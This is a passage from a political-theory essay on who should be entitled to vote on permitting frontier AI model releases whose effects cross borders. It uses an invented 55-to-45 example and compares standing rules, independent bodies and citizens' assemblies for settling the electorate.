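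The 55 therefore have a self-interested reason to keep foreigners out of the vote, whatever they believe about democracy, and their 45 opponents at home have the same kind of reason to let the foreigners in. A preliminary vote on whom to include would not help if people voted for whichever answer favored the outcome they wanted on the release. The home country would then exclude the foreigners by 55 to 45, while all 200 people together would include them by 110 to 90.

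Now suppose the company's next model is for medical diagnosis, and 45 people at home and 65 abroad want it. The home country alone would reject the release, but a joint vote would approve it by 110 to 90. Anyone who wanted foreigners included to stop the first model has a reason to want them excluded to stop this one. One way to prevent people from choosing voters to get the result they want is to decide who takes part separately from whether to permit a release, and before anyone knows which release is coming.

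### Making the rule before the case

This conflict of interest is much older than AI. In his chapter of Fung and Gray's volume, Goodin observes that people who can vote tend to resist giving the vote to others, because it dilutes their own. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the radical newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* expressed hope that people who gained the vote would help those still without it, but the middle classes were slow to extend the vote once they had it.

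One partial remedy for self-interest is to leave decision makers unsure who will gain from a decision. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, examines rules that do this. The "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Real legislators know who they are, so constitutions usually make the effects of a decision uncertain instead. They may require laws to be general, to apply only to future conduct or to take effect after a delay. In the United States, for example, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election, when some of the members who voted for it may have lost their seats.

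Vermeule writes about the US Constitution and doesn't discuss votes for foreigners, but his reasoning extends to them. If the home country had made a rule about foreign voters before either model existed, its people could not have known whether the rule would help them win, so they would have had to argue about whether foreigners ought to have a vote.

European standards for referendums include a similar safeguard. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) opposes writing rules for one particular referendum and holds that changes to the fundamental rules should not apply within a year of their enactment. It makes an exception for rules in a constitution, because a government usually cannot change those without the opposition's agreement.

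The political theorist Tomer Perry comes closest to a published case for separating the two decisions. In *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, he argues that current voters cannot be the ones to decide whether non-voters get the vote, since that decision concerns the non-voters too. He concludes that boundaries need a "separate and special procedure". He thinks the timing of the referendums on Scottish independence in 2014 and Brexit in 2016 was arbitrary, and that people manipulated who could vote to get the result they wanted. EU citizens living in Scotland could vote in the independence referendum but not in the Brexit one.

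Goodin offers a more practical argument for standing rules by comparing them to employment. A firm that needs the same work every week saves effort by hiring someone instead of finding and bargaining with a new day labourer each morning. Similarly, people who affect one another repeatedly do better with standing rules than with a new negotiation every time. If companies release several frontier models a year, arguing over who should have a say in each release could take longer than arguing over the release itself.

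### What people would still know

The hypothetical vote also shows a weakness in this remedy, because people in the company's home country know the company is based there even if they don't know what the next model will do.

Suppose the two countries consider letting each other's people vote on every release. Without an agreement, a voter has 1 percent of the votes on each of her own country's decisions and none on the other country's. With one, she has half a percent of the votes on every decision in both. If each country makes five releases a year, her shares add up to 5 percent with or without the agreement, so she has no selfish reason to refuse it. If her country makes nine releases and the other makes one, her total falls from 9 percent to 5, while a foreign voter's rises from 1 percent to 5. Frontier AI is much closer to the second case, since a few countries have nearly all the leading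 companies. Their citizens would know in advance that a rule including foreigners would reduce their influence.

Attitudes to AI may also be stable. Someone who wants this year's model released will probably want next year's released too, so a year's delay would leave her almost as sure which rule favors her. She would be less sure if the rule covered every serious risk that crosses borders, including reactors, dams and dangerous pathogens, because her country might lead in AI but lie downriver from another country's dam.

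Goodin also wants a shared body to have wide responsibilities, but for a different reason. He would create a higher tier of government for matters that cross borders, with a vote for everyone those matters affect. He argues that equal votes are fair there if the body handles enough different issues for people's stakes to balance out over time. Stakes may not balance out on a single-purpose body, such as a school or water board. A body that voted only on AI releases would have the same problem, because a translator or a hospital patient might have an unusually large stake in nearly everything it decided.

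Uncertainty also has drawbacks. Vermeule points out that rules of this kind deprive decision makers of useful information and make them less active, because people who cannot see what they would gain have less reason to act. Both problems would affect a rule about who votes on AI. The people writing it might not foresee a group that a later model harms, and a country that couldn't tell whether foreign voters would help it might never make a rule at all.

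### The proposal determines whom it affects

A more basic objection is that nobody can list the people a release affects until they know what the company wants to release. Goodin makes the related argument that who is affected depends on which options are up for a vote. The company in the example might offer its model only in its own country, sell it worldwide or publish the weights. A list of voters drawn up for the first plan would be far too short for the third.

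The two decisions can still be separated despite this objection if the rule is a test for who may take part instead of a list. A law could let people take part if independent evaluators expect a release to put them at serious additional risk, and officials could identify those people after the company applies. However, this only separates writing the test from deciding on the release. Whoever applies the test will know which model is at issue, and the 55 could argue that the risk to foreigners isn't serious instead of arguing that foreigners shouldn't vote.

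The company could also exploit the test by describing a modest release at home, getting permission from a small electorate and then widening the release. To prevent this, the permission would have to cover only the release described, and any significant change would have to reopen the question of who takes part.

Miller's objection goes further, because he wants to settle who takes part at the same time as what they decide and where the decision applies. The invented vote supports him. Suppose the 65 opponents abroad object only to the danger to themselves, and the company could confine the model's effects to its own country. A domestic release would then pass by 55 to 45 and leave those 65 unharmed. But if one body fixes the electorate at 200 and then asks only about a worldwide release, the proposal fails, and the 55 go without a model they could have had without endangering anyone abroad.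 The 35 people abroad who wanted the model would not get it either way.

This compromise wouldn't work for a model that can attack computers anywhere, because selling it only at home wouldn't confine the danger. Miller suggests combining two populations into one unit when their interests are so entangled that neither can decide without seriously affecting the other. That supports a joint vote, but only after someone has considered whether the effects could be contained.

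Perry wants a separate procedure for setting boundaries and also, like Miller, thinks that membership, jurisdiction and territory should be examined together. These positions are compatible because a single procedure could settle all three for a class of decisions. For example, it could give a joint body power over models capable of serious cyberattacks and leave other models to each country. Whether to permit a particular model would be decided later. On this reading, Miller's argument counts against choosing the electorate separately from the issues it decides, but not against settling both before a particular company applies.

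### Which problem of the demos separation can solve

Someone still has to adopt the rule. If the 100 people at home adopt it, foreigners have no say in whether they get a say. If all 200 people adopt it, someone has already decided to include the foreigners. Separating the two decisions therefore only moves the regress back a step. In *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, Theuns makes a similar objection to standards such as the all-affected principle, arguing that turning any of them into policy is unavoidably political.

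How serious this is depends on which problem is meant. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, distinguish three problems that they think theorists often confuse.

The procedural problem, the regress, arises only if a democratic decision requires an earlier democratic decision about its rules. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that it doesn't. They imagine a monarch who is about to lose power and decrees that everyone may speak and vote on equal terms. If the people then debate an issue fairly and decide it unanimously, their decision seems democratic, even if they would have voted against the monarch's decree. Standard definitions of democracy don't include the requirement either. And since democracies grew out of undemocratic governments, the requirement would mean that no democracy has ever made a democratic decision.

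This is a good answer to the complaint that separation doesn't end the regress, because a rule of inclusion can be acceptable even if its origin was imperfect. But it doesn't make every origin harmless. If the monarch had let only his friends vote, a fair debate among them would not have made their decision democratic. Likewise, the home country could start legitimately by admitting foreigners on fair terms, but it could not make an unfair exclusion legitimate by calling it a starting point.

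The conceptual problem is whether the meaning of "democracy" determines who belongs to the demos. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson doubt that it does, since members could have equal power under either the all-affected or the all-subjected principle. They don't think this makes democratic decisions impossible, because the reasons for valuing democracy can determine who belongs even if the word's meaning doesn't. Deciding permission to deploy separately from who gets a voice doesn't affect this problem, because making a rule earlier doesn't change what the word means.

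The value-focused problem is whether those reasons supply an answer. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think they do, but different reasons supply different answers. Someone who values democracy because it gives people influence over what affects them would include all 200 people in the example. Someone who values it, in the spirit of Schumpeter, as a way of replacing those in power might include only the 100 at home, who live under the government. The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends the view that democracy is part of relating to one another as equals. That view gives Earthlings no reason to vote with Martians they never deal with, but it probably gives people at home some reason to vote with foreigners who use the model or suffer from it. How strong that reason is depends on how close a relation has to be.

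Deciding early can make it harder for people to choose a theory of democracy because of the result it gives, though it cannot show which of these values is correct. When considering the first model, the 55 would probably find the view about replacing governments attractive, and their opponents would prefer the view about influence. With the medical model, some of them would switch views. Separation can therefore help people keep to their answer to the value-focused problem when it becomes inconvenient, but it solves none of the three problems by itself. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson don't discuss timing, so this conclusion goes beyond their argument.

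### What happens while people are still deciding

Settling who may vote takes time, and somebody may act in the meantime. In the United States and the European Union, a company can release a frontier model unless a government stops it. Under that default, the 55 could get their way without winning a vote by prolonging the argument about foreigners until the company released the model. If the law barred the release until the argument was over, the 110 opponents could block it by prolonging the argument. A separate first stage therefore helps whichever side prefers the default. This objection comes from the example rather than the published debate about boundaries, but it may be the most serious practical one.

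A deadline would limit what either side gains from delay. Suppose the model has to stay off the market while officials settle who votes, but they have only 60 days. If they miss the deadline, every group with a plausible claim takes part. The 55 would then gain nothing by delaying, since missing the deadline would give the foreigners a vote, and the opponents would gain two months at most. However, some people with little at stake would also vote. Lagerspetz showed that they could change the result, so this should be a last resort.

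The default could also depend on what the company wants to do. Publishing weights is irreversible, so the case for waiting is strong. A company can withdraw a service, which makes a limited trial more reasonable, although withdrawing it would not undo an attack already carried out. But if the medical model would save lives, some patients may die while waiting out the 60 days, so a shorter deadline might be justified for models of that kind.

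A default also protects people only from those it binds. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), no single organisation controls the model, the computing power and the deployment, and once a model's weights are published, there is no single firm that officials could monitor from within. If a developer in a third country is about to publish an equivalent model, the default protects the 110 opponents only until that developer publishes. One home country's default would work much better if other countries with leading developers adopted it too.

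### Three ways to organise the decision

The following designs are invented for comparison, though parts of them have published precedents. All of them could use the same electorate in the end. They differ in who controls the steps before the vote:

| Design | Who sets the agenda | What happens before a decision | How a wrongly excluded group can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing rule of inclusion, then permission case by case | The company, by applying; an impartial body checks the question | The model stays off the market | To a court, which can add the group before the vote |
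| An independent body that sets the participants for each case | The company, though the body can reject a proposal too vague to show whom it affects | The model stays off the market; after 60 days, disputed groups take part | To a separate tribunal with the power to postpone the vote |
| One assembly that settles both | Petitioners start the process; the assembly chooses the options | Existing law applies, so in the US or the EU the company may release the model | By a new petition, unless a court can overrule the assembly |

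The standing rule protects best against the conflict in the invented vote. Before any company applied, the two countries would agree on a test of who may take part and on which kinds of model it covered. When a company applied, officials would use the test to determine the electorate, which would vote on that model alone. The countries could revise the test from time to time, but a revision would not affect applications already under way.

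Referendum law provides a model for appeals. The Venice Commission recommends a court-controlled procedure for adding voters wrongly left off the register, and says that polling stations should not make such decisions on voting day. It also recommends that an impartial body check beforehand that the question is clear. The Commission's code lets states restrict the vote to their own nationals, so it would not by itself help people abroad, but the same procedure could work for a wider electorate.

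Some appeals might still be unresolved on the day of the vote. Suppose 15 people say that officials wrongly excluded them, and they cast ballots that stay sealed. If the release has failed by 20 votes, their ballots can't change the result and nobody needs to open them. If it has failed by 10, a court must decide whether the 15 had a right to vote. It should rule before anyone opens their ballots, so that the judges don't know which ruling would release the model.

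The main weakness of a standing rule is that it may fit new cases badly. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini argues that no single principle suits every practice. This is a reason to prefer an independent body that can judge each release separately. Such a body could recognise a kind of harm that the people who wrote the rule had not thought of.

The independent body's members would know which model was at issue, so it would need another safeguard against bias. Vermeule distinguishes between rules that conceal who will benefit from a decision and conflict-of-interest rules, which ensure that the decision maker won't benefit. In 1791 the members of France's Constituent Assembly, who were writing a new constitution, made themselves ineligible for the first legislature under it. Members of the independent body could similarly give up their own votes on the release and any shares in AI companies.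 They would still have opinions about AI, and they would know from polls how each group was likely to vote. If the home government appointed them all, it could choose people who shared the majority's view. Having both countries appoint members would be fairer but might lead to deadlock.

Some people would also object to unelected officials deciding who may vote. *Who Should Decide?* discusses a similar dispute about courts that strike down laws. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers such rulings undemocratic because nobody elected the judges, while Ronald Dworkin thought they could be democratic if they promoted the equality on which democracy rests. Valentini would instead judge such courts by whether they serve values like equality and stability better than the feasible alternatives. By that standard, the independent body would probably be better than letting the 55 judge the foreigners'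 claim, as long as it published its reasons and a separate tribunal could correct it.

The third design gives both questions to one assembly. Perry suggests a scheme by the political theorist Stuart White as a possible starting point for settling boundaries. In White's scheme, if enough citizens sign a petition for a constitutional amendment, a citizens' assembly examines it and decides what, if anything, to put to a referendum. An AI version could let the assembly choose both the options and the voters for each option. Landemore and Tang's global assembly could in principle do this, though they proposed it for a different purpose.

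An assembly like this could best meet Miller's objection. It might notice that the model could be sold safely at home and put that option to the home voters, which a body that only listed participants could not do. But its members would also know how their choice of voters would affect the result. If they came only from the home country and resembled its population, 55 percent would favour the release and have a reason to leave foreigners out, whereas 55 percent of an assembly drawn equally from both populations would oppose it and have a reason to let foreigners in. Deliberation might change some minds, but whoever selected the members would strongly influence the outcome. The rules for petitions also matter, because people abroad could not start the process if only citizens could sign.

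Appeals are weakest under this design, since the assembly that excluded a group would normally hear that group's complaint. An outside court could help only if it could postpone the vote or suspend the release. The Germans who complained about Hinkley Point C won their case after construction had begun, and a similarly late victory would help even less for people who objected to publishing a model's weights.

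The standing rule seems the best of the three for releases that resemble earlier ones, especially if an independent body applies it. For an unfamiliar kind of model, the body might need more freedom to depart from the rule, in return for stricter appeals. The single assembly seems better suited to revising the rule every few years than to approving individual models, because its members would not be considering a particular release while they revised it.

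None of this gives the 55 a reason to accept a rule that would have defeated them. They might accept one in exchange for something, and the people abroad can offer access to their markets, where the company wants to sell. Their governments could keep its models out until they had a say in releases. A market as large and rich as the European Union could make that threat effective, but Kenya could not on its own.
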